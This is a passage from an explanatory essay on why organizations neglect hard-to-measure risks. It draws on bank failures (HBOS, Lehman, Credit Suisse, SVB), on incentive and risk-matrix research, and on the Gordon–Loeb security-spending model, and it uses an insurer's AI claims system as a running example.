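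Firms that avoided large unexpected losses tended to use several measures with different assumptions, and their managers questioned the results. These firms doubted the rating agencies and employed people who could value complicated securities independently. When nobody could agree on a price, some made a trading desk sell part of a holding to see what price it would get. Some also took note when trading partners disputed the value of collateral, which could be an early sign that their own figures were wrong.

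The firms with more serious problems tended to accept the results of their main risk system. Several of those that lost money calibrated some of their stress tests with the same historical data as their VaR, so they learned nothing new from those tests. At some firms, managers resisted harsher tests and found larger hypothetical shocks less plausible.

To see why several measures help, take the $1 billion holding with protection against the first 2% of losses. The figures are invented, but the reports a manager might receive could look like this:

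| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Position net of hedges | $0 |
| One-day 99% VaR, estimated from calm years | About $0 |
| Loss if the price falls by 1% | $0 |
| Loss if the price falls by 20% | $180 million |
| Face value of the holding | $1 billion |

A manager who receives only the first three results has no reason to ask about the holding. Face value is a crude measure, since it makes a safe government bond look as dangerous as a subprime CDO. But it requires no estimate of probability, and several firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that simple limits of this kind were useful for spotting concentrations of risk. The insurer with the AI system could similarly cap the value of the claims that the system settles each week without human review, even if nobody can estimate the chance of a serious failure.

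Early warning also made a difference. At some firms, managers raised concerns with top executives as early as the summer of 2006, up to a year before managers at other firms did, when selling or hedging was still fairly cheap. By the second half of 2007, hedging had become too expensive.

The supervisors knew which firms had lost money when they judged their practices, which may have made the successful firms' practices look wiser than they were. They relied mainly on discussions with the firms, which they do not name. They also finished their work before the crisis ended, and warned that new weaknesses might appear. The firms that did better differed in other ways too, such as how much their leaders knew about capital markets and how much authority their risk officers had. Better measurement would not have stopped the firms that recognized the danger and accepted it. The Swiss Commission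 says its inquiry confirmed the supervisory group's findings, but it was a member of that group.

The comparison shows that the risk was at least roughly measurable. A few firms had models for valuing super senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007 and could consider selling or hedging in time. UBS lacked good data on the underlying loans, such as the year they were made, but a bank could have collected that data. UBS mismeasured its exposure, so its losses are not an example of a measurable risk displacing one that nobody could measure.

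Super senior CDOs were too new to have a long price history, so some firms used the history of AAA corporate bonds instead, which produced a low estimate of the new risk. This may be more worrying than having no estimate, because a blank entry in a risk register might at least prompt someone to ask a question. An insurer would make a similar mistake if it scored its AI system using the error record of the software that the system replaced.

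### When pay follows the measured task

Accurate measurement can also lead people to neglect unmeasured work if an organization pays them for what it measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is the debate over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

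The insurer's head of claims has a similar choice. She can spend an hour settling claims, which the firm can count, or checking the AI system's decisions, which is hard to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, she will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and an hour is equally tiring whichever task she does. On a fixed salary she doesn't mind how she divides those hours, so she will follow the firm's instructions. If the firm adds even a small bonus for each claim she settles, she gains by spending all her time on claims. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the work is worth nothing without it, the firm does best to pay no bonus.

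That is an extreme case, because real tasks are rarely such perfect substitutes. The model also gives a more general rule. If the employer can measure one task accurately and the other not at all, the best bonus for an extra hour of the measured task is

bonus = M − s × U

where M is the value to the firm of another hour on the measured task, U is the value of another hour on the unmeasured task, and s is the number of unmeasured hours the employee gives up for each extra measured hour.

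Suppose an extra hour of settling claims is worth $200 to the insurer but takes half an hour away from checking the AI system. If an hour of checking is worth $300, the best bonus is $200 − 0.5 × $300, or $50. If an hour of checking is worth $500, the best bonus is −$50, and the insurer should discourage the employee from settling more claims. But if checking the system also made claims quicker to settle, a bonus for settling claims could lead to more checking.

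The insurer can't use this rule without estimating U, which it finds difficult. If its managers treat U as zero because they have no figure for it, they will set the bonus at $200 and get very little checking. The bonus will seem to be working well because the number of claims settled will go up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for their model. Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, where it was hard to measure what each salesperson had sold. The model predicts this because employees usually have weaker financial incentives than independent agents and so have less reason to neglect tasks such as keeping customers loyal. But the study is about how companies organize their sales, and it doesn't show anyone neglecting a risk.

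The model fits only part of what happened at UBS. The Commission describes traders pressing risk control staff for quick, favourable decisions, and a tendency to do checks and valuations as quickly and sparingly as possible. Rewarding speed and profit would produce this behaviour. But the model assumes that people know the neglected task is valuable, whereas many at UBS sincerely believed the securities were safe. Incentives may explain why they did so little checking, but the AAA rating better explains why they thought so little was needed.

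In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the remedy is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a separate job with weaker incentives. The insurer could pay its head of claims for speed and give the checking to someone on a fixed salary. This is an economic argument for a separate risk function, whose staff identify and limit risks independently of those who take them. The remedy works only if the firm already considers the checking worth a salary.

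### Risk matrices

Many organizations rank their risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood grades along one side and severity grades along the other. Each cell has a rating, often shown as red, yellow or green. In some versions, staff multiply the two grades to get a score.

Suppose the insurer grades likelihood from 1 (less than 1% a year) to 5 (more than 50%) and severity from 1 (under $100,000) to 5 (over $50 million). Forged claims have a 20% annual chance of costing $500,000, which might earn a 4 for likelihood and a 2 for severity, for a score of 8. The AI failure has a 0.1% annual chance of costing $100 million, so it gets a 1 and a 5, for a score of 5. Yet both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the AI failure would cost $1 billion, its expected loss would be ten times as large, but it would still score 5, because the top severity grade covers every loss over $50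 million.

Multiplying the grades in a risk matrix is part of the problem. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the grades are only ranks, like finishing positions in a race, and that multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. A severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2, and might be a hundred times as bad.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can do worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example. It uses a grid with two grades on each side. A risk that is low on both frequency and severity gets a low rating, one that is high on both gets a high rating, and the rest are medium. The more severe risks are also the rarer ones, so that frequency and severity always add up to the same total.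 With scales from 0 to 1, a dividing line at 0.5 and a total of 0.75, three risks might look like this:

| Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The largest risk has the lowest rating, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the table. A risk that is low on both scales must have a severity between 0.25 and 0.5, so the product of its two values is at least 0.125. Every medium risk has a product below 0.125. The matrix is therefore wrong whenever it ranks a medium risk above a low one, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

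Errors this bad depend on severe risks being rare. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox says that matrices can be very useful when likely events are also the most harmful, but that the opposite pattern may be common in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this opposite pattern in many settings where people use matrices, because risk managers have already made the most serious harms less frequent.

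Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, but the matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order. Errors appeared only when the researchers added invented infections to fill a gap in the data. The matrix was very coarse, however, and some infections rated low carried a thousand times as much risk as others with the same rating. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organizations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but should not rely on them alone. That seems fair, although blood services have unusually good records of how often infections occur, whereas the likelihood and severity grades for a novel risk would both be guesses.

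Risk matrices sometimes rank frequent small harms below rarer, larger ones, even when the small harms add up to more. Krisper retells an example from Cox and his colleagues that uses the matrix in a US military safety standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the small spills medium because each is negligible, and the weekly spill high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Diffuse risks get overlooked this way, and combining the entries afterwards may not help. According to an international risk assessment standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, a matrix gives no way to work out how many low risks equal a medium one. That would make it hard to combine the forty departments' entries on overreliance on AI.

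In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) argues that a lack of data, the usual defence of matrices, does not justify them, because filling one in also requires experts to judge probabilities and losses, and their judgements are unreliable. Experts also interpret the labels differently, so one person's "unlikely" may be another's "likely". Wall would have the experts help build a quantitative model instead, and Krisper recommends estimating ranges and simulating the results.

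Estimating a novel risk in numbers still involves guesswork, but it reveals how much. If one of the insurer's managers put the chance of the AI failure at one in 1,000 and another put it at one in 10,000, both would choose "less than 1%" and might believe they agreed. With numbers, they would see that their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Even a correct ranking of risks would be a poor guide to spending, because it leaves out what the remedies cost and how well they work. Cox argues that organizations can't allocate money effectively using a risk matrix's categories. Suppose a high-rated risk has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and halving it would cost $900,000. A medium-rated risk has an expected loss of $200,000, and halving it would cost $20,000. A manager who works down the list from the top will spend $900,000 to save $500,000, and may have nothing left for the second project,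 which would save $100,000 for $20,000.

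## Who speaks for a risk inside a bank

Measuring a risk prevents losses only if someone acts on the result, and the people who measure a bank's risks are rarely the ones who decide how much risk to take. The risk function does most of the measuring, usually under a chief risk officer. Her power to act on a worrying result depends on whom she reports to, whether she can speak to the board or veto a deal, how the bank pays her, and how many capable staff she has.

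Suppose the insurer's risk officer wants to stop its AI system from settling more than $2 million of claims a week without human review. If she reports to the head of claims, her boss can drop the idea before anyone else hears of it. If she has access to the board, the head of claims has to argue against it there. A veto would shift the burden of persuasion to the head of claims, because the limit would stay in place until the risk officer agreed to lift it. If her bonus depends on the claims department's results, a strict limit costs her money. If her only two assistants spend their time filling in forms for the regulator, she may never find out that the system needs a limit.

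A limit is easier to get than a budget because setting one takes no money, but it can lead to a budget. Once the system reaches $2 million a week, the claims department can grow only by hiring people to review claims or by paying for tests that justify a higher limit. The money then comes from a manager who wants to spend it. This works only if the limit holds when the business reaches it, and official inquiries into four banks describe limits that did not.

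### HBOS

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which failed in October 2008. In *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), two UK financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, blame the collapse on poor control of lending in the corporate division, overseas expansion without regard to the risks, and vulnerable funding.

Jo Dawson, the first director of Group Risk, the bank's central risk department, told a parliamentary commission that Group Risk could not veto any decision. The director reported to the chief executive and sat on the executive committee, but Dawson said the role "was not an authority, it was an influence". HBOS paid the risk staff inside each division partly according to how well that division did. When the corporate division reached its limit for lending to a particular sector, the responsible committee typically raised the limit without thinking enough about the extra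 risk.

Three people held the director's job in about three years, and none was a risk specialist. Dawson's background was in sales. The chief executive, James Crosby, told the bank's supervisor that she had to succeed in the post to "use it as a launch pad for a more senior role". Someone who expects to be promoted by the executives she is supposed to restrain has a reason to go easy on them. HBOS had hired a headhunter to look for outside candidates, but after the supervisor accepted a favourable review of the bank's risk management, it decided on an internal candidate because that was much cheaper. By the end of 2005 the bank's three most senior and qualified risk staff had left.

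One of them was Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk, who lost his job at the end of 2004. He alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing the job well. In *HBOS collapse*, a newspaper article whose headline called him "finally vindicated", Moore (2015) wanted all the bank's former directors and senior managers referred for investigation, not just ten.

The regulators' account of his dismissal is less clear-cut. The accounting firm KPMG interviewed 28 people for HBOS, found no evidence that Moore had lost his job for doing it too well, and blamed his poor relationships with colleagues. The regulators considered the review comprehensive but thought KPMG was the wrong firm to do it, because it was the bank's auditor and Moore had been a partner there. Poor relationships are weak evidence against a risk officer, because doing the job properly annoys people. However, Moore's dispute was with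 the retail division, and he told the supervisor that he got on well with the other divisions. His case may show how HBOS treated people who challenged it, but not that the bank silenced a warning about the corporate loans that contributed heavily to its failure.

According to Peter Hickman, the third director, Group Risk challenged the retail division more effectively than the corporate one. This fits the idea that measurable risks get more scrutiny, since the retail division had long records of how its many similar loans had performed, while the corporate division's data were poor. In April 2008, 22% of the corporate division's credit ratings were out of date. But Dawson said Group Risk's most difficult relationship was probably with the corporate division, so poor data were not the only obstacle.

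HBOS's property lending shows how a bank can miss a risk that is spread across departments. In May 2006 a group committee asked for the total exposure to property across all divisions, but several businesses could not supply the figures. The committee wanted the report to go to the executive committee. In July an updated version still had many gaps, and it went instead to the finance director and the incoming chief executive for use in the annual plan. That plan contained no strategy for improving the data. HBOS therefore had trouble seeing that its loans to commercial developers and to private landlords could go bad together.

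The FCA and PRA conclude that the board gave risk too little time and attention, which supports inattention as an explanation. But Angela Smith, another of the senior risk managers who left, told the supervisor in 2005 that the board had deliberately left risk management short of resources. The supervisor noted that she had wanted the job Dawson got, which might have coloured her view. If Smith was right, the board had noticed the need and chosen not to pay for it.

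HBOS got less oversight than it might have even from the risk staff it did pay for, because Group Risk spent much of its time preparing for new international capital rules, known as Basel II, and working on the supervisor's requirements for treating customers fairly. The FCA and PRA think this inevitably distracted some staff from overseeing the business. This is a fairly good example of familiar work with specific, recurring regulatory deadlines displacing the more open-ended task of watching for unspecified problems in corporate lending.

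### Lehman Brothers and Credit Suisse

Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, compared its risk every day with a firm-wide limit on how much it could expect to lose. According to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2010), Lehman assured the Securities and Exchange Commission in writing that the limit was a "binding constraint". But Valukas (2010), the court-appointed examiner, found in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* that the bank "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls", as quoted by CNNMoney (2010). The Los Angeles Times' *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault* adds that the bank raised limits after exceeding them and left its riskiest property and private equity investments out of its stress tests.

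Lehman's risk function was in a weak position to prevent this. According to the testimony, in 2006 and 2007 it reported to the head of a business line rather than directly to senior management. In the third quarter of 2007, Lehman replaced its well-regarded chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, with its chief financial officer, who had no experience managing risk. Financial Training Partners, a training company, says she was replaced after she resisted an increase in the risk the firm would accept. The timing suggests that her resistance was the reason, but doesn't prove it.

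A growing firm sometimes has good reason to raise a limit. But if the managers who want to exceed a limit can also raise it, the limit won't stop them. It would help if they had to convince someone whose pay and promotion did not depend on the deal.

An independent risk function can also fail to use its authority. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a client defaulted. The client was Archegos, a firm that managed the family fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) to investigate, and the firm conducted more than 80 interviews. The TRADE's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* reports that Archegos often exceeded the bank's limits on exposure to it and that the bank's risk divisions repeatedly failed to act. Moharkan (2021), in *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos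 fiasco reveal?*, quotes the official conclusion that the bank failed to control excesses "across both lines of defense", meaning the investment bank, which dealt with Archegos, and the risk function.

Several explanations fit this case, each at a different level of the bank. Hetzner's *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* (2021) reports that senior managers did not know about the exposure until Archegos collapsed, which looks like inattention. The staff who knew had a reason to tolerate it. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* describes a business that feared losing the client more than it feared the risk, and that deliberately reduced the margin, the collateral Archegos had to provide. Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021) quotes a passage describing the business as "focused on maximizing short-term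 profits". Two people shared the job of running the business, and each believed the other was in charge.

The finding that senior managers knew nothing deserves some caution, because a board that commissions an inquiry may prefer to hear that the fault lay lower down. But the exceeded limits are hard to dismiss. Credit Suisse, like Lehman, had a number that showed the problem, and nobody with enough authority used it in time.

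### Silicon Valley Bank

Of the four cases, Silicon Valley Bank is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that familiar, measurable risks displace novel ones. It failed because of interest-rate risk, which every bank has and bankers know how to measure and hedge.

The bank took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and invested much of the money in securities that would not mature for years. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced it had sold $21 billion of securities, at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day. The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure says the bank had exceeded its limits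 for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that the bank's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down on 29 April 2022 and that the bank did not fill the post until December. The vacancy explains only part of the bank's problems, since the bank had been breaching its limits for years before she left. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that she lacked the experience for a large bank, so replacing her was an attempt to strengthen the risk function. A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the function in the meantime, but the vacancy still removed one check on the managers in a critical year.

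The bank measured interest-rate risk in two ways. One estimated how a change in rates would affect net interest income, the interest the bank received minus the interest it paid, usually over a year. The other estimated the effect on economic value of equity, the present value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. The estimates showed rising rates increasing the bank's income but reducing its economic value of equity. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept included only the income measure. The board's risk committee heard about breaches of the limits on economic value of equity, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did.

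In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and deposits of $90 billion, leaving equity of $10 billion. Its assets have a duration of five years, meaning that they lose about 5% of their value if interest rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits at a fixed low rate also become less of a burden on the bank when rates rise, and the benefit is larger if customers leave their money there for longer. The estimated loss therefore depends on the assumed duration of the deposits:

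| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion (32%) |
| Four years | $5.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion (14%) |

If the bank's limit were a 25% fall in equity, changing the assumption from two years to four would end the breach without changing the securities the bank owns or the deposits it owes.

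Silicon Valley Bank based the new assumption on a consultant's study and in-house analysis, which the Federal Reserve considered poor support. As rates kept rising, the bank soon breached the limit again. In October it also changed the assumptions in its liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it would have enough cash if customers withdrew their deposits. The test had shown a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion at the end of August, and the changes lowered the cash it required by about $13 billion. The managers' intent is unclear, but the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* conclude that in both cases the bank reduced its measured risks instead of fully addressing the real ones. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that the bank also dropped economic value of equity from its last annual report, published two weeks before it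 collapsed.

These managers were paying attention to interest rates. In early 2022 they saw signs in the bond market that a recession was coming, and they worried that rates would fall and reduce the bank's income. They began removing the bank's hedges against rising rates in March and had removed them all by July. The bank could not be sure which way rates would go, so it had reason to keep some protection against both possibilities, although the managers might have looked prudent if rates had fallen.

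Incentives probably explain more. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk, and they favoured the risk measure more closely tied to next year's profit. The bank's financial risk group tended to collaborate with the business rather than challenge it. Internal auditors had been finding faults in the bank's management of interest-rate risk since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get them fixed. One could say that a measure tied to profit displaced a less welcome measure of the same risk, but that is a much narrower claim than saying that familiar risks displace novel ones.

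The Federal Reserve had its own failures to explain. It supervised the bank and kept rating its management satisfactory, partly because profits were good. But a separate review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), also points to early signs of market risk that the bank did not heed and hedges that it removed.

### Do banks with stronger risk functions lose less?

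The four inquiries, like the one into UBS, cover only banks that lost money, so studies of larger groups of banks are a better test. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). In the 2013 version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had less tail risk (the risk of extreme losses), fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was also followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

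The risk officer's reporting line also seems to matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis. The study's performance measures included the return from buying a bank's shares and holding them throughout.

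Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers, which makes it hard to tell whether the officers themselves prevent failures. Suppose that 40 of 100 banks are cautious, each with a 5% chance of failing in a crisis, and the other 60 are aggressive, each with a 20% chance. Thirty of the cautious banks and ten of the aggressive ones have a strong risk officer, but the officers have no effect. The expected failure rate is still 8.75% among banks with a strong officer and 17.5% among the rest. A researcher who could not observe caution directly might conclude that strong risk officers halve the failure rate.

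Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks' later results with their earlier scores, which helps rule out the possibility that losses led banks to change their risk functions. A bank's caution could still explain both its score and its results. The comparison could also understate how much good risk officers do, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them.

Changes that regulators pressed for are better evidence, because they depend less on how cautious each bank was. *Risk governance*, a later US study, examined banks that adopted new standards after regulators intervened. Banks whose boards began setting out how much risk they would accept then performed significantly better, and this change was also strongly associated with tail risk. However, some banks may have adopted the standards more willingly than others.

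Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee did not lower a bank's risk on average. They argue that a well-functioning committee can be valuable without making the bank less risky. A bank that understood its risks better might reasonably avoid some and take more of others. But a committee can also receive a warning that has no effect, as when Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee knew about the exceeded limits for years.

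### Did the bankers know?

If bankers knew a crash was coming and carried on for their bonuses, a stronger warning would have made little difference. One way to check whether they knew is to look at what they did with their own money.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked in securitization, the business of turning loans into securities. Managers who expected house prices to collapse could have sold their homes, rented for a while or put off buying a bigger house. The average manager did none of these things between 2004 and 2006, and some groups increased their own exposure to housing especially aggressively. This is good evidence against the idea that the managers were selling other people investments in a market they expected to collapse.

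It is weaker evidence about the risks of particular securities. According to Mortgage News Daily's *Study Suggests Mortgage Market Insiders Just as Oblivious to Housing Crash*, the managers typically did not expect whatever risks they saw in subprime loans to cause problems in the wider housing market. Someone could think a bundle of loans was poor and still expect their own house to rise in price. People also have reasons other than profit to keep a home, such as their children's school.

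Chief executives' shareholdings are a more direct test, because a bank's shares depend on all its risks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that bank chiefs did not reduce their holdings in anticipation of the crisis or during it, and lost very large sums as a result. Banks whose chiefs were paid more in options, or received a larger share of their pay as cash bonuses, did no worse than others.

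This does not rule out incentives as a cause. Suppose a chief executive collects $200 million in pay and share sales over eight years, then loses $150 million on shares he had not sold. He would have had good reason to sell them if he had foreseen the crash. But he is still richer than a cautious rival who earned $50 million over the same period and lost nothing, so the prospect of large early gains could have encouraged him to take risks even if he did not expect a disaster. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found some evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were better aligned with those of shareholders. Perhaps shareholders wanted those risks too, in which case paying executives in shares would not have made them more careful.

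Incentives and inattention are also hard to separate, because a manager who earns more each year that house prices rise may sincerely overlook signs that they will fall. But both studies make deliberate deception a less likely explanation for the behavior of most of the people they covered.

They also describe typical managers and chief executives, and a bank full of optimists may still employ a few worried people. UBS had its internal auditors, and HBOS had risk staff who argued in late 2008 that the corporate division should set aside more money for bad loans. Changing how their colleagues were paid might have made those colleagues more willing to listen. A veto over new lending, or direct access to the board, would have given them some influence even if their colleagues remained optimistic.

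## Why prevention loses to other spending

A risk officer who gets a hearing still has to show that preventing a loss is a better use of money than hiring salespeople or launching a product. Managers may turn her down because they misjudge the risk, or because they have correctly calculated that the money is better spent elsewhere. Economists who study computer security have worked out how much a company should spend on prevention, so it is possible to check whether a refusal was justified.

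### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, the company chooses the amount z that maximizes

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

where z is the extra money spent on security, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, S(z, v) is the probability that it succeeds after the company has spent z, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs. The part in square brackets is the reduction in probability that the money buys. Multiplying it by L gives the expected saving, and subtracting z gives the net benefit.

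Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. A company should therefore keep spending until an extra dollar reduces expected loss by only one dollar.

One of their formulas for S is v / (αz + 1), where α measures how well the spending works. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, and $200,000 cuts it to a third. With this formula, the best amount to spend is

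z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

or nothing, if that comes out negative. Suppose an attack is certain and a successful one costs $10 million. If the probability of success is 50%, αvL is 50 and its square root is about 7.07, so the company should spend 6.07 / 0.00001, or about $607,000. Lower probabilities justify much less:

| Probability of a breach without extra spending | Expected loss | Best spending | Probability after spending |
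|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5,000,000 | $607,000 | 7.1% |
| 5% | $500,000 | $124,000 | 2.2% |
| 1% | $100,000 | $0 | 1% |

At 1%, the first dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss, and every later dollar saves less.

The company has to use its own estimate of v, and a low estimate can remove the risk from the budget. If the true probability is 5% but managers think it is 1%, they will spend nothing and miss a net gain of about $153,000. The opposite mistake costs less, since spending $124,000 on a 1% risk wastes about $68,000. A zero budget may also be harder to correct than a small one, because nobody is paid to collect the evidence that would raise the estimate.

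March and Shapira found that managers tend to ignore very small probabilities. In the model, a perfectly rational company may also ignore some of them, but the cut-off depends on the size of the loss. With the same α, a company should spend nothing to prevent a $10 million loss if its probability is 1% or less, but for a $100 million loss the cut-off is 0.1%. Managers who dismiss every risk below 1%, regardless of the size of the loss, are therefore not following the model.

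The insurer's AI failure, with a 0.1% chance of costing $100 million, is exactly at this cut-off, and so are its forged claims, which have the same expected loss of $100,000. One good reason to fund only fraud prevention would be that it works better. If α were five times as large for fraud, so that the first $20,000 halved the risk, the insurer would do best to spend about $25,000 on preventing it. But uncertainty about α is not in itself a reason to spend nothing on the AI failure. The value of the first dollar depends on the average of the plausible values of α, so a remedy that might work very well can be worth trying even if it might fail.

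The cut-off also depends on the formula. Under Gordon and Loeb's other formula, S = v^(αz + 1), the company should spend about $33,000 on the 1% risk in the table, and spending reaches zero only when the probability falls to about 0.15%. This formula also implies that some assets are too exposed to be worth protecting. With a loss of $400,000 and the same α, the company should spend nothing if the probability is above roughly 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a planned sale of a business unit. So many people may know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved.

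### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a company should never spend more than about 37% (1/e) of its expected loss. For the formula in the worked example, the maximum is 25%. They left open whether the limit holds more generally.

In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a formula that satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and can justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical assumption, he got close to 100%. Spending that much makes sense if a company can eliminate a risk completely for slightly less than the expected loss, and each dollar removes about the same amount of risk until none is left. Willemson also notes that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of formulas describes a real security problem.

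The Gordon–Loeb model also leaves out attackers who respond to a company's defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the model's spending levels are too low for a wide range of initial vulnerabilities. But spending more isn't always worthwhile, even with an attacker in the model. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender does best to spend nothing more and accept the remaining risk if prevention is too expensive.

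Gordon's testimony to Congress, *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2007), described the model as a framework rather than an absolute solution. That seems the right way to use it. Applying the model requires managers to state how likely they think a loss is and how much the remedy would reduce that likelihood, but they should not treat 37% as a target or a ceiling.

### Waiting for a breach

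The Gordon–Loeb model covers a single period, so a company can't use it to decide when to spend. In 2003 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn, used an example to argue that a company may do better to postpone some security spending until it knows more. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) retells that example.

A company's head of security wants to hire consultants for a year. They charge $1 million, with no refund and no discount for starting late. They would prevent breaches costing either $200,000 or $40,000 a month, and the two amounts are equally likely. After one month the company will know which amount is correct.

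If the company hires the consultants now, it expects to save $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, there is a 50% chance it will learn that the breaches are expensive, hire the consultants for the remaining 11 months, and gain $1.2 million. Otherwise it won't hire them. The expected gain from waiting is $600,000, which is $160,000 more than from hiring now. Waiting costs the company $200,000 if the breaches are expensive, but avoids a $520,000 loss if they are cheap.

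The chief financial officer in this example is right to refuse the request, even though the head of security, who is responsible for any breaches, would rather hire the consultants immediately. But this depends on the contract. If the consultants charged a twelfth of the fee each month and the company could cancel at any time, hiring them now would be worth about $37,000 more than waiting. A risk officer who expects to hear "not yet" might therefore do better to ask for a short trial.

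The company might also learn from other companies how much breaches cost. Gordon and colleagues calculate that if this information predicted the monthly saving with 85% accuracy, the company could expect to gain $646,000 by acting on it, or $600,000 by waiting for its own breaches. If the accuracy is above 72% and the information suggests that breaches are expensive, it is worth hiring the consultants immediately.

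Waiting works in this example because breaches are frequent enough for the insurer to estimate the odds from a month of them. With a rare risk, it would learn almost nothing by waiting. Suppose the insurer thinks its AI system is equally likely to have a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-10,000 chance of failing each year. After ten years without a failure, it should still put the probability of the higher figure at 49.8%, down from 50%.

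Waiting is also the worse choice when the first loss could be very large. If the company in the example had even a one-in-300 chance of losing $50 million in the first month, and the consultants could prevent that loss, the expected cost of waiting would rise by about $167,000. That would make hiring them immediately the better choice. The case for acting early is even stronger if the company might not survive the loss, or if nobody can undo the harm, as when medical records leak. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their 2002 model because it assumes a company cares only about the average outcome, which is unrealistic when a loss could ruin the company.

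Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered major breaches, including the retailer Target, and concluded that companies increase security spending immediately and significantly after a breach. They consider this consistent with a wait-and-see approach. But Target told investors it would "accelerate a previously planned investment of approximately $100 million" in more secure payment cards. It already knew of the remedy and intended to buy it. The breach may have added pressure as well as information, so the rise in spending doesn't show that the earlier delay was calculated.

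### Losses that fall on other people

A company that estimates every probability correctly may still spend too little for society, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose a breach has a 5% probability and does $10 million of harm, of which the company bears $2 million and its customers $8 million. Using the formula from the worked example, the best amount to spend is $124,000 when L is the full $10 million. But the company counts only its own $2 million, which makes αvL equal to 1, so it does best to spend nothing.

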